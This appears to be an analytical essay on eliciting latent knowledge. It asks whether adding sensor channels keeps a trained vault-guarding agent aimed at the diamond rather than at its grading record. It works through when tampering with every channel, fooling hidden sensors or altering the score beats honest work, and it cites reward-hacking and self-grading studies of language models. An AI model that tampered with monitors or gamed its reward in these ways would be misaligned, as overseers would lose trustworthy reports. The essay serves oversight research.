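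Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing a reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it can forecast the footage, so the direct translator can often answer early, while the human simulator has to wait for the forecast. In their counterexample, a very competent robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the reporter can already predict that the person will believe the diamond is safe, even though its fate is still open. A reporter penalized for using late variables might therefore answer "safe" at that point.

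With three independent channels, the robber can't use that shortcut without first tampering with all three, so extra channels should make this penalty work better. They wouldn't help if all three sent their readings through one recorder, because tampering with that recorder alone would determine what the person believes.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising reporters for working with too many different predictors. The direct translator depends on many details of one particular predictor, while the human simulator depends only on where a predictor represents the footage, so it works with many. Adding channels makes this penalty less effective. A human simulator that also needs the plate's reading and the inspector's report depends on more of the predictor's variables, so it would work with fewer predictors and be harder to distinguish from the direct translator. Their own counterexample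 to the penalty is a human simulator that memorises what its predictor should look like and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other.

Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed further measures. Some would penalize the reporter for each of the predictor's internal values it reads. A human simulator with more channels has more values to read, but sometimes it takes fewer values to determine what the person will believe than to determine what is true. Others would compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the reporter needs to answer questions. Human simulation might produce the shortest code, because it can discard everything in the state that has no meaning to a person. The Center replies that such a code may be infeasible to compute and that compression does seem to make the human simulator's job harder.

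### What networks learn when several cues predict the label

This arithmetic assumes that training favours short descriptions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large neural networks perform well on new data, and finds that they all rely on a preference for simpler models among those that fit the training data perfectly. These explanations concern the simplicity of individual models, and they lack a proof comparable to the classical one, which links the simplicity of a *class* of models to success on new data. Experiments are therefore needed to establish how closely networks follow description length.

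Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested the idea directly by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but two other cues also helped to predict it. One was the digit's colour, a simple cue whose link to the answer varied between groups of images. The other was a watermark in a column of pixels at the edge, which revealed the group an image came from. The researchers could make this cue more complex by adding watermark patterns for a network to memorise. They then estimated which cue would give the shortest two-part code for each amount of data. They report that, as the amount of data grew, the networks' reliance on the cues changed in the same way as the best compressor's.

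That path depends on the amount of data, because a hypothesis is described only once, while its errors add bits with every example. With little data, a simple but unreliable cue gives the shortest code. With more data, a complex cue can give a shorter code if it predicts the labels better. Suppose a list of 30 unlike channels takes 600 bits, 400 more than the intended goal, and predicts the grades better by 0.02 bits per episode. The list gives the shorter code after 20,000 episodes. With 60 channels, the same advantage would take 50,000 episodes to offset the longer list. Adding channels therefore delays the switch from the intended goal to the list, but the switch is ruled out only if the record has no predictive advantage.

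The experiments by Marty and colleagues, like the others below, are mainly relevant to lists. None of them gave the network a single input that summed up all the other cues, as a final score does. The networks also only classified examples and had no world model for a goal to point into.

An older paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), found that networks can ignore every cue except the simplest. The researchers built data in which each of many features predicted the label perfectly. One feature separated the two classes with a single cut, while each of the others needed several cuts because the classes alternated in bands. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones together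 had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images when they placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four kinds of network relied on the digit alone, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the vehicles. Ensembles of separately trained networks still used only the simplest feature in the researchers' test data.

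This result suggests that if a camera's reading were much easier to extract than any other evidence, a network might rely only on the camera, however many complicated channels the designers added. This might happen even if the channels sometimes disagreed. In a further test, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature right only 95% of the time and left the complex ones perfect, and the networks still relied on the simple one. They classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly but only about 95% of new ones, so they had presumably memorised many of the exceptions. An agent that matches nearly all its training grades could likewise have a goal that points at one channel. However, Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of cuts, not in bits, and by that measure a working camera and a working pressure plate could be equally simple.

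When two cues are similarly easy to use, networks tend to use both. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained networks to distinguish city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched it in 95%. An ordinarily trained network was 97.6% accurate on similar images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading and by 11.2 points when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the two separate losses. An accurate cue could usually make up for a misleading one, so the network was much more vulnerable to coordinated fakes than to a single fake.

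Li and colleagues also found that reducing a network's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on the other. One method, which resampled the training data to break the link between object and label, increased the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 15.4 points to 60.2. Reliance also shifted from one cue to the other during ordinary training. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After a second pass, both figures were a little over 70%. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known type of cue, kept the loss to 5.9 points when both cues were misleading. Designers could use such a method only if they knew in advance which cues to guard against.

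Later work tries to explain how the cues combine. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers trained on several shortcuts, suggests that a weak cue may reduce reliance on a strong one but describes the interaction as unknown. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proposes that the network combines cues by weighted vote. In his simplified model, a cue that is right a fraction p of the time has weight ln(p / (1 − p)), and the network adds the weights on each side. Alavi discloses that he used AI tools to draft the proofs and run the experiments, and that a separate AI-based review checked the proofs.

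Under this rule, adding a channel to the vault can shift the agent's judgment from the diamond to the record if training rewards the agent for consulting that channel. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's direct evidence about the diamond matches the grade 99% of the time, which gives it a weight of 4.6, and that each channel matches the grade 95% of the time, which gives it a weight of 2.9. If there is one channel and someone fakes it, the evidence about the diamond outweighs it by 4.6 to 2.9. If there are two and someone fakes both, they outweigh that evidence by 5.9 to 4.6, even though the second channel makes a single fake less effective. The model assumes that the cues err independently. Its labels also come from the true class of each example, whereas the vault's grades come from the channels themselves, which favours the record further.

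Alavi's tests on images came close to the additive rule. He trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The networks were 99.2% accurate on pictures like those in training and 0% accurate on the worst combination of misleading cues, although the animals alone were enough for about 73% accuracy. The effects of changing one cue at a time predicted the effects of changing several almost exactly. When Alavi randomised all four cues during training, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 70.9%. Randomising only some of them also improved the worst case, but it could lower accuracy on pictures where a randomised cue had previously helped counteract a misleading one.

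This remedy depends on correct labels when some cues are left unaltered. In Alavi's linear model, with otherwise perfect training data, one mislabeled altered example among 1,000 made the model fail completely on the worst combination after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for such mistakes.

With eight cues, reliance became harder to detect. When Alavi randomised four of them during training, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading, so protection against some cues did not carry over to the rest. Changing any single cue rarely altered an ordinary network's answer, because the other seven together had more influence. A test for changed answers found no reliance on any cue in three of five training runs, while a test for changes in the strength of the answer detected reliance on all eight. Designers who checked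 an agent by faking one channel at a time could make the same mistake, concluding that its judgment didn't depend on the record when it depended on all the channels together.

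## When tampering with every channel is the best plan

Suppose training has produced an agent whose goal is the composite record. Each night, it can guard the diamond, or let it be taken and fake the readings. It chooses whichever plan is more likely to earn a good grade. Adding channels can change which plan the agent chooses without changing its goal.

### How many channels it takes

Suppose that guarding the diamond succeeds 60% of the time, that the grading rule is "all positive", and that the agent can fake each channel with probability 0.9, independently of the others. (The figures here and in the worked cases below are illustrative.) Faking all n channels succeeds with probability 0.9^n, which is 0.66 for four channels and 0.59 for five. The agent therefore tampers if there are four channels and guards the diamond if there are five.

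In general, if honest work succeeds with probability h and each fake succeeds with probability p, guarding is the better plan when p^n < h. The number of channels then has to be greater than

ln h / ln p

An agent that can fake each channel with probability 0.99 will tamper until there are 51 channels.

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Channels needed if each fake works 90% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
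|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 120 | 1,204 |
| 60% | 5 | 51 | 511 |
| 90% | 2 | 11 | 106 |

Making each fake ten times less likely to fail raises the required number of channels about tenfold.

The table assumes that untampered channels never make mistakes. If each one confirms a real success only 99% of the time, guarding earns a good grade with probability 0.6 × 0.99^n, which also falls as the designers add channels. If the agent's fakes work 90% of the time, guarding now becomes the better plan at six channels instead of five. If the fakes work 99% of the time, they are as reliable as the instruments, and no number of channels makes guarding the better plan.

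Under "majority", the agent only has to fake more than half of the channels. When each fake works 90% of the time, tampering succeeds 90% of the time against one channel, 97% against three and 99% against five. Extra channels make tampering more likely to succeed under this rule, as long as each fake is more likely to work than to fail.

### Failed attempts and discovery

An agent with enough time can combine the two plans by guarding the diamond first and faking the readings only if a thief gets away. With five channels, this earns a good grade with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.59, or about 0.84, compared with 0.6 for guarding alone. Even with fifty channels, trying to fake the readings slightly improves the agent's chances, so adding channels won't stop it from trying if a failed attempt leaves it no worse off.

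Failed attempts are often conspicuous, however. With five channels, about 41% of attempts leave at least one channel reporting the theft, almost always while others report success. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* describes how overseers can use such inconsistent readings to learn what tampering looks like. Suppose a good grade is worth 1 to the agent, an ordinary bad grade 0 and a discovered attempt −1, and the overseers discover every attempt that fails. An agent that has to choose one plan now switches to guarding the diamond at three channels instead of five, or at 23 instead of 51 if its fakes work 99% of the time. An agent that has already lost the diamond would otherwise get a bad grade, so with fakes that work 90% of the time, it gives up tampering only when there are at least seven channels.

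Getting caught deters the agent only if it affects something the agent's goal covers. If the agent cares only about tonight's record, getting caught is no worse than any other bad grade. If it also cares about later records, it has a reason to avoid being replaced or facing stricter checks. It has no such reason to fake a sensor outside its record, and *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* argues that any trade-off would be enough to stop it from doing so.

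In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) measured how a penalty for tampering affects small reinforcement learning agents. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. They also received a limited reward for relieving simulated needs, and the tampering action reset those needs directly. With no penalty, only 1 of 20 training runs learned the task. With a penalty of 0.01 per use, 3 of 20 did. With penalties of 0.1 and 1, all 20 did, as they had when the action was unavailable.

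The change between 0.01 and 0.1 roughly matches the incentives. In a smaller version of the task, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty for it exceeds about 0.011. But that policy reaches the goal whatever the penalty. When the penalty is small, it uses the reset and then does the task as well. The agents that failed were therefore doing badly even by their own reward, so calculating the best plan may not predict what a trained agent will do. Metoyer's environment also penalized every use automatically, whereas the vault's designers would first have to notice the tampering.

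### Shared weaknesses and access to the score

Multiplying the probabilities for each channel assumes that faking one doesn't help with the next. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the channels share a weakness that lets the agent fake all of them at once, and that otherwise it fakes them separately as before. Its chance of success is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^n, so guarding becomes the better plan at nine channels instead of five. The chance of successful tampering stays above 30% however many channels are added. If the chance of a shared weakness were 70%, tampering would always beat honest work that succeeds 60% of the time.

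The weakness could be a single network that carries all the readings, or one company that maintains all the instruments. It could also be the agent's general ability to find and defeat sensors. In its post on counterexamples, the Alignment Research Center considers an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. If one method works on most kinds of sensors, the thirtieth sensor will add little protection.

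Automatic verifiers may be especially prone to shared weaknesses when they are all language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine such judges provides about as much evidence as two independent judges. The first five provided the equivalent of 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added 0.22. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and at that level a panel of any size would stay below about 2.6 independent votes.

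A panel of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better, and was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Varying the model family, prompt style or random training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Adding a second copy of one judge, trained from a different seed, raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

These estimates describe how much information the votes contain, so they can't simply replace n in the calculation. As a rough illustration, though, ten independent channels would reduce the chance of successful tampering to 35%, while 3.51 would reduce it only to 69%, which is still better than honest work. The judges in both papers were making ordinary mistakes, but an agent trying to fool the whole panel would look for mistakes that all the judges make, so the problem could be worse than these correlations suggest. A camera, a pressure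 plate and a person probably share fewer mistakes than ten language models do.

If an agent can alter the final score, the number of channels doesn't matter, because the agent can leave every reading accurate. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is supposed to gather diamonds in a world that also contains rocks. The agent can change the parameters that set how much each object is worth, so its best policy is to make rocks worth as much as diamonds and collect both. Adding sensors would make the count of rocks more accurate but wouldn't prevent this.

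*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that one action produces the maximum reward in every state of the world, and that the expected reward for honest work is below the maximum. The best policy is then to take that action every time, whether honest work succeeds 60% or 99% of the time. The proof assumes that the action is always available and never fails. Most tampering doesn't meet that condition, but tampering that is certain to change the score comes close.

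Africa and Ting also trained two language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the self-assigned grade served as the reward, one model's rewards on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. With an external grader, quality was about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so some of the inflation was unrelated to reward. The other model kept 75% accuracy in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so an agent with access to its score may still do some of the task.

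### Dependence on ability and difficulty

The same set of channels can keep one agent honest and fail to restrain a more capable one. Suppose the vault has twenty independent channels under "all positive", and three agents have to choose between guarding and tampering:

| Agent (illustrative) | Honest work succeeds | Each fake succeeds | All twenty fakes succeed | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
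| Weak | 30% | 50% | about 0.0001% | guard |
| Capable | 60% | 90% | 12% | guard |
| Very capable | 80% | 99% | 82% | tamper |

The very capable agent is the best of the three at protecting the diamond, but it tampers with every channel instead. Small improvements in faking a single channel compound across twenty, so the chance of faking all of them rises steeply between the second agent and the third. Greater ability wouldn't lead to tampering if the chance of protecting the diamond also rose fast enough. For example, an agent that could protect the diamond 99% of the time would still do so.

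Experiments with language models support the general pattern, although they mostly concern shortcuts in tests rather than tampering with several channels. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by exploiting the grading process. Harder versions of the tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly. The median successful solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions. Two models that had never cheated on the standard tasks did so in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones, although neither increase was statistically significant on its own. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer systems.

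Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar relationship when they varied the difficulty of three puzzles, for example by allowing fewer guesses in *Wordle*. Cheating increased steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and most of the puzzles. In the machine learning tasks of *BAITBENCH* (2026), cheating declined as datasets grew. The proposed explanation is that more data makes the honest solution easier to find, while agents take the shortcut more often when it is still the easiest way to a high score.

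More capable models might therefore cheat less on any particular task because they can complete it honestly. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tests, found that cheating generally fell as models solved more problems, but it could not rule out that cheating had only shifted to harder tasks. Such a shift would be consistent with the vault calculation, because an agent that guards against ordinary thieves might still fake the readings when an exceptional thief arrives.

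### Whether to rely on hardened sensors

Designers can also make each channel harder to fake, which reduces p instead of increasing n. Thaman tested this by protecting the files used in grading, restricting what the models could read and adding stricter checks. Cheating fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The measures worked much better together than any one did alone. He concludes that environment design is a practical first line of defence, though he expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

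Proponents of redundant, hardened sensors think good conduct is worth having even if it depends on realistic limits to the agent's abilities. If the agent guards the diamond because it can't fake the record, the diamond is still safe. Hardening the sensors during training also prevents successful fakes, and even one successful fake can shift the odds strongly towards the record-pointing goal.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers how far sensors could be hardened against tampering. He imagines designers installing many redundant sensors, and researching and attacking them to find out how they might fail. Other AI systems could help with this work, so people wouldn't have to match the agent unaided. Overseers could also reject any plan whose recorded actions and observations might plausibly have resulted from tampering,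 without needing proof that it had occurred. Many of the most worrying plans involve building or recruiting another agent to do the tampering, and close supervision might catch that step.

He still objects to relying on this approach, partly because the agent might take a reading to be whatever ends up in a dataset at a data centre. An AI that gained enough power could alter that data later, however well the sensors worked at first. In the vault calculation, this would be a form of access to the final score, and more sensors wouldn't help.

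His other objection is to a world in which the most capable AI systems would all prefer to tamper and are prevented only because the defenders have more physical power. Such a world would be vulnerable to a mistaken assumption or an outside shock. He acknowledges that careful analysis of the actual risks might ease this concern. He also warns that repeatedly improving the sensors could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

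Christiano also describes a less demanding use of hardening, which is to make sensors robust enough that an AI can't defeat them by accident. A system that tries random plans would then be very unlikely to find one that fools every sensor. If only a deliberate search could find such a plan, the system doing the search might have to represent the difference between tampering and doing the task, and designers might be able to detect that. Christiano thinks both steps would be difficult, especially showing that the part of the system that proposes plans must be able to make the distinction.

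The hardest practical problem with hardening the channels may be judging how much margin is left. If honest work has a 60% chance of success, an agent guards the diamond whether its chance of faking every channel is 12% or 59%, so the designers can't tell from its good behavior how close it is to switching to tampering. They would have to estimate its chance of faking every channel by attacking the channels themselves, and their estimate could be too low if the agent were better at tampering than they were.

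## Channels left out of training and sets of channels that change

Designers may catch an agent tampering by watching a *held-out channel*, whose readings they never use to train it. Suppose they grade the vault's agent on the camera, the plate and the inspector, and also hide a microphone under the floor. An agent whose only goal is a high grade has a reason to fake the first three channels but not the microphone. If the microphone picks up drilling on a night when the other channels all indicate success, the designers know something is wrong.

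### Showing the hidden readings to a human judge

In the Alignment Research Center's post on extra sensors, Christiano gives a counterexample to a version of this proposal in which people check the hidden sensors before labeling the training cases. The microphone is then no longer fully held out, because its recording can change the labels the AI learns from. If the AI can infer that the microphone exists, it can match the labels by predicting the recording, and a search guided by its answers will look for plans that fool the microphone too.

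The person who proposed held-out sensors replied by writing the possible reporters as functions. A is the action sequence, S1 is the known sensor's readings, and S2 is the hidden sensor's readings.

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| D1(A, S1) | where the diamond is |
| H1(A, S1) | where a person who saw A and S1 would think it is |
| D2(A, S1, S2) | where the diamond is, taking S2 into account as well |
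| H2(A, S1, S2) | where a person who saw A, S1 and S2 would think it is |

Christiano's worry is about a further function, H1′, which takes the same inputs as H1 but gives the answers of the better-informed person:

H1′(A, S1) = H2(A, S1, P(A, S1))

P(A, S1) predicts the hidden sensor's readings. Suppose a plan lets a thief drill through the floor while the camera replays old footage. H1 returns "in the vault" because the footage looks normal, but P predicts the noise of a drill, so H1′ returns "stolen". If the plan also muffles the drill, P predicts silence and H1′ returns "in the vault". A search guided by H1′ would therefore favor the plan that muffles the drill.

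The proposed fix is to train a function F2 on all three inputs, using cases in which the hidden sensor decides the label. The designers would stage situations in which S2 contradicts what A and S1 suggest, and F2 could label them correctly only by believing S2. It wouldn't matter whether F2 ended up closer to D2 or to H2. To score plans, the designers would then use

F1(A, S1) = F2(A, S1, a fixed recording of nothing happening)

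A plan gains nothing under F1 by muffling the drill, because F1 always supplies a silent recording.

The proposer called this idea half-baked, and it has a drawback. F2 has learned to rely on the microphone for what happens under the floor, so it treats the silent recording as evidence that nobody is drilling there. A noisy burglary may then score as well as a night without one, as long as the camera shows a diamond. With the fix, silencing the real microphone no longer improves a plan's score, so the designers can listen to that microphone and reject the plan, but the fix doesn't direct the search towards the diamond.

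The fix also depends on the designers controlling the agent's data. The proposer argued that an agent trained only on data from before the microphone was installed, with no information about the designers' past decisions, would be unlikely to plan around that microphone. This is plausible for a narrowly trained agent, but one that has learned a lot about people will know that they build microphones and sometimes hide them. Removing that knowledge could make the agent worse at its job. An agent that operates the vault might also come across the microphone after training.

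### Reusing a hidden check

Even if no microphone readings reach the training data, the designers will probably change something when the microphone reveals tampering. They might keep retraining and checking until an agent passes, and each failure makes a later pass less reassuring.

Suppose the designers think their training method is equally likely to be good or bad. A good method produces an honest agent 90% of the time, an agent that fakes only the graded channels 9% of the time, and an agent that also fools the microphone 1% of the time. For a bad method, the figures are 10%, 80% and 10%. If the first agent passes the check, it is about 90% likely to be honest. If three agents fail before one passes, the method is almost certainly bad, and the passing agent is only about 50% likely to be honest.

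The calculation assumes that the same method produces each agent independently. If the designers adjust the method until the microphone's readings match those of the other channels, they may select for agents that falsify what it records. They would learn more by switching to a substantially different method after a failure, or by holding back other channels that they had never consulted.

### Why a planner might leave hidden sensors alone

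*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses held-out sensors without a reporter or a human judge. A predictor forecasts both the graded readings and the held-out readings for any plan, while a planner chooses the plan with the highest expected score on the graded readings alone:

best plan = the plan that maximises E[u(graded readings) | plan]

The formula doesn't include the held-out readings, so a plan that fakes only the graded sensors scores the same as one that fakes every sensor if both produce the same graded readings. But if faking the held-out sensors uses any resources that could make the other fakes more reliable, the planner will leave the held-out sensors alone. The designers can then compare the predicted readings from the graded and held-out sensors and look for a mismatch.

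This argument avoids Christiano's counterexample by assuming that the designers wrote the planner's goal. An agent that learns its goal from grades might learn "every sensor in the vault reports success", which covers the microphone even though no grade depended on it. That goal fits the training data as long as the microphone never reports a problem when the graded channels report success. Holding a channel out therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's learned goal will exclude it.

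A planner can also fool a hidden sensor by accident. Suppose taping a photograph over a camera takes one unit of effort per camera, and making a convincing glass replica of the diamond takes ten. With one graded camera, the planner chooses the photograph, and a hidden second camera reveals the deception. With twenty graded cameras, photographs would take twenty units, so the planner makes the replica, which fools the hidden camera too. Extra graded channels can therefore make a hidden channel of the same kind less useful. A hidden instrument that measured how well the stone conducts heat would still distinguish glass from diamond, so held-out channels should differ in kind from the graded ones.

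The argument makes an exception for an outside adversary. A thief who wants to deceive the designers has reason to fool every sensor, and a planner that optimizes only for the graded ones has no reason to stop him. What the designers can do depends on what he knows. If he hasn't noticed a tiny flaw in the diamond, the fake image he puts in front of the cameras won't show it, and the designers can look for the difference by comparing it with earlier footage. This fails if he set up the fake before the footage began. If he can run the predictor, he can see what it forecasts and do the opposite, which might make the problem unsolvable even in principle. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* expects that a solution exists for a thief who can copy every detail of the real diamond but has no access to the predictor, but it doesn't offer one.

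### Randomly placed and hypothetical sensors

Designers could make a set of sensors harder to learn by choosing it at random. One proposal specifies a camera by six numbers, three for its position and three for its direction. The designers repeatedly draw these numbers at random, install the camera they specify, and train a model to predict what it records. Christiano calls the resulting model Predict+. It takes a description of a sensor and returns a reading, so the designers could also use it to predict readings from sensors they had never built. They could show a judge the predicted readings of many hypothetical sensors, or search for one whose reading would change the judge's mind.

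Christiano's first worry is that Predict+ has learned only from sensors that existed. Suppose it receives a description of a sensor and can work out that the vault has no such sensor. It could predict what the sensor would have shown, as the designers want, or it could predict the readings that would appear in a dataset where somebody had typed that description. Such a description would mean that something strange was going on, so the readings predicted the second way might have nothing to do with the vault. Both methods give the same predictions for every real sensor. Christiano finds it plausible that a model that understands the world well would more naturally use the second, because the first involves reasoning about a physically impossible situation, which no training case required.

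Designers could try to add training cases that separate the two methods. For example, they could film the vault before installing a microphone and train the model to predict the microphone's later recording from the earlier film. A model that expected no sensible reading from an absent microphone would make errors on these cases. However, the designers have to produce the recordings somehow, and the model could learn to predict the output of their procedure instead of what an absent sensor would have shown.

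Christiano's second worry is that accurate predictions may not reveal the tampering. If an AI searches for sensors and tampers with all of them, it would also have tampered with the hypothetical sensor, so the correct prediction for that sensor is the tampered reading. In a more extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room with copies. If a person cracks an egg to test whether it is real, the machines imitate the sound and quickly make a yolk. No additional sensor would help, although Christiano notes that this matters only if the overseers can't see anything suspicious in the actions that build the machines.

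Designers could also add a new channel after the agent has acted. They might ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose a problem with the sensors, such as building an X-ray machine that reveals an empty room. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors and make a safe vault look suspicious. Designers could try to avoid this by trusting only short experiments, on the theory that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

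In Christiano's counterexample, undoing the effects of 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. An experiment of 10 steps can therefore expose a simple tampering attempt that took 200 steps. But if the AI has spent more than 2,100 steps tampering, exposing it takes more than 200 steps, which is longer than a simple attempt from scratch. A test based on short experiments would therefore miss the most thorough tampering.

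### Dretske's argument from several routes

Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar question about animals. When a rat sees a snake, light from the snake forms an image on the rat's retina, and the image triggers a state in its brain. The *distality problem* is to explain why that state is about the snake, the more distant cause, rather than the image. Fred Dretske argues in "Misrepresentation" (1986) that a creature with several routes to an object can have states that are about the object itself. Garson explains and defends this argument in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*

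Dretske concedes that if a creature has only one way of detecting something, there is no principled way to say what its internal state is about. If a bacterium finds north with an internal magnet, nothing settles whether its state is about north or about the magnet. But suppose either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can trigger the same state in a rat. Since either is enough, the state isn't about the image or the sound. The snake seems to be the only candidate that isn't arbitrary.

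Some animals can learn new ways to recognise the same thing, and Dretske uses this to answer the objection that the state might be about "the image or the sound". A kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise their smell. At any given time a finite list of signs triggers the state, but the list can keep growing while the snake remains the same, so no fixed list describes what the state is about throughout the rat's life.

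Dretske's composite is a disjunction, because any one sign is enough. The vault's composite under "all positive" is a conjunction, because the agent needs every reading. This makes a large difference to tampering, since each route the rat learns gives a trickster another way to fool it, while each channel in the vault gives the agent one more reading to fake. But the rat's state can occur without any particular sign, and the grade in the vault can be bad despite a good reading from any particular channel. So in both cases a single route is ruled out, and the composite remains a rival to the object.

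### Objections to the argument

Philosophers disagree about whether Dretske's reply works. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to show how a state could misrepresent the world. Garson responds to a related difficulty, that the rat's state might have two contents, the snake over the rat's whole life and a list of signs at each moment. He denies that the state is ever about a list, because the rat's brain has a mechanism for responding to whatever signs the rat has learned, and none whose function is to respond to one particular list.

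Garson's answer suggests another rival to the snake as what the rat represents. The description "whatever signs the rat has learned" refers to signs, but it isn't a finite list and it stays correct as the rat learns new ones. So an open-ended set of routes rules out every fixed list, but doesn't by itself rule out a general description of the routes.

Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, make the disjunction objection with a frog that sees a fly. The fly can cause several retinal states, each of which triggers the same brain state. That brain state indicates that one of the retinal states occurred, but not which one. They therefore conclude that what a state indicates can't solve the problem on its own.

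Their own solution penalizes complexity. They score a model of what causes the brain state with the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. In their example, the model with flies as the cause has one parameter, while the model with ten retinal states has one for each state. The last row below adds a model to their example, in which the ten retinal states share a single effect. The row assumes that this model fits the data as well as the one with ten separate effects.

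| Cause of the brain state | Probability of the data | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 0.1 | 1 | −3.303 |
| Ten retinal states, with separate effects | 0.9 | 10 | −10.105 |
| Any of the ten retinal states, with one shared effect | 0.9 | 1 | −1.105 |

The fly model scores much better than the model with ten separate states, even though it fits the data much less well. With the same fit, it would also score better than a model with four separate states. This supports the idea that extra routes favour the object. But the grouped model scores better than the fly model, and would do so with any fit better than 0.1. Roche and Sober allow a similar grouping elsewhere in the paper, where "flies or pellets" counts as a single cause with one parameter. The penalty therefore favours the fly model only when the rival model has to treat each route separately, just as a longer list of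 channels favours the diamond only when the agent has no shorter way to describe them. Their criterion compares how well models are expected to predict, and they don't claim that it determines what the frog's state is about.

Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines theories that use only causes and probabilities to determine what a state is about. They consider eight basic theories, two of them equivalent, and 240 combinations. None can explain both why a state is about an object instead of its nearer effects and why it is about one kind of thing instead of a disjunction. On one theory, a state is about whatever is most probable given that state. This can favour the object when it has many possible effects on the retina, because each effect may be less probable than the object. But they point out that the object might still be no more probable than the disjunction of all those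 effects.

Most of the other theories fail on distance because the nearer cause *screens off* the more distant one, meaning that once we know whether the nearer cause occurred, the distant one adds no information about the state. Similarly, once the three readings are known, the diamond's location adds no information about the vault's grade. Roche and Sober find one formula that passes both of their tests, but it fails a stricter version of the disjunction test, and they don't endorse it. They regard the wider search for such a theory as unfinished.

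Dan Lloyd's theory of representation is closer to the vault, because it requires several channels to fire together. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes Lloyd's imaginary creature Squint, which moves towards light. Its two light detectors have overlapping fields of view, and an internal signal occurs only when both fire. Lloyd holds that the signal is about a light in the area of overlap. Two separate lights, one in each detector's field, could also trigger the signal, but he excludes them because they aren't a single natural event and because he expects one light to be the more probable cause.

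Aizawa replies that light travelling from the overlap to the two detectors is also a single event, and that the signal makes this event more probable than the presence of a lamp in the overlap. A lamp there can trigger the signal only if its light reaches the detectors, and the signal can sometimes occur with no lamp there. By Lloyd's standard, the signal should therefore be about the light arriving at the detectors. Aizawa also points out that a second detector need not narrow the possibilities, because two detectors together can cover the same area as one. Two channels that respond to the same things do little to distinguish the object from its effects.

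### Rotating the channels

Designers could copy the rat's open-ended set of routes by changing the channels regularly. Suppose the vault has thirty sensors, and each night the designers draw three at random and grade the agent on those alone. No fixed list of three sensors predicts the grades for long. The rule "all thirty sensors report success" also mispredicts the grade whenever an unused sensor malfunctions. Rotation therefore meets Dretske's condition that no fixed composite stays correct.

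But the description "every sensor in use tonight reports success" is correct every night. It is about as short as "every reading the grader uses is good", which took 35 bits in the earlier illustration, and it doesn't get longer when the designers add a new kind of sensor. If the agent's world model has a variable for the final score, a pointer to that variable also stays correct under every rotation. Rotation rules out lists, which were already the longest descriptions of the record when there were many channels.

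Dretske's argument is more convincing for a rat because a rat probably has no concept of "whatever signs I currently use". An agent early in training, or one that knows nothing about graders, may also lack this concept. Rotation could then favour the diamond by making the agent's simplest alternatives wrong. As with long lists of channels, this helps least with an agent that understands how people train AI systems.

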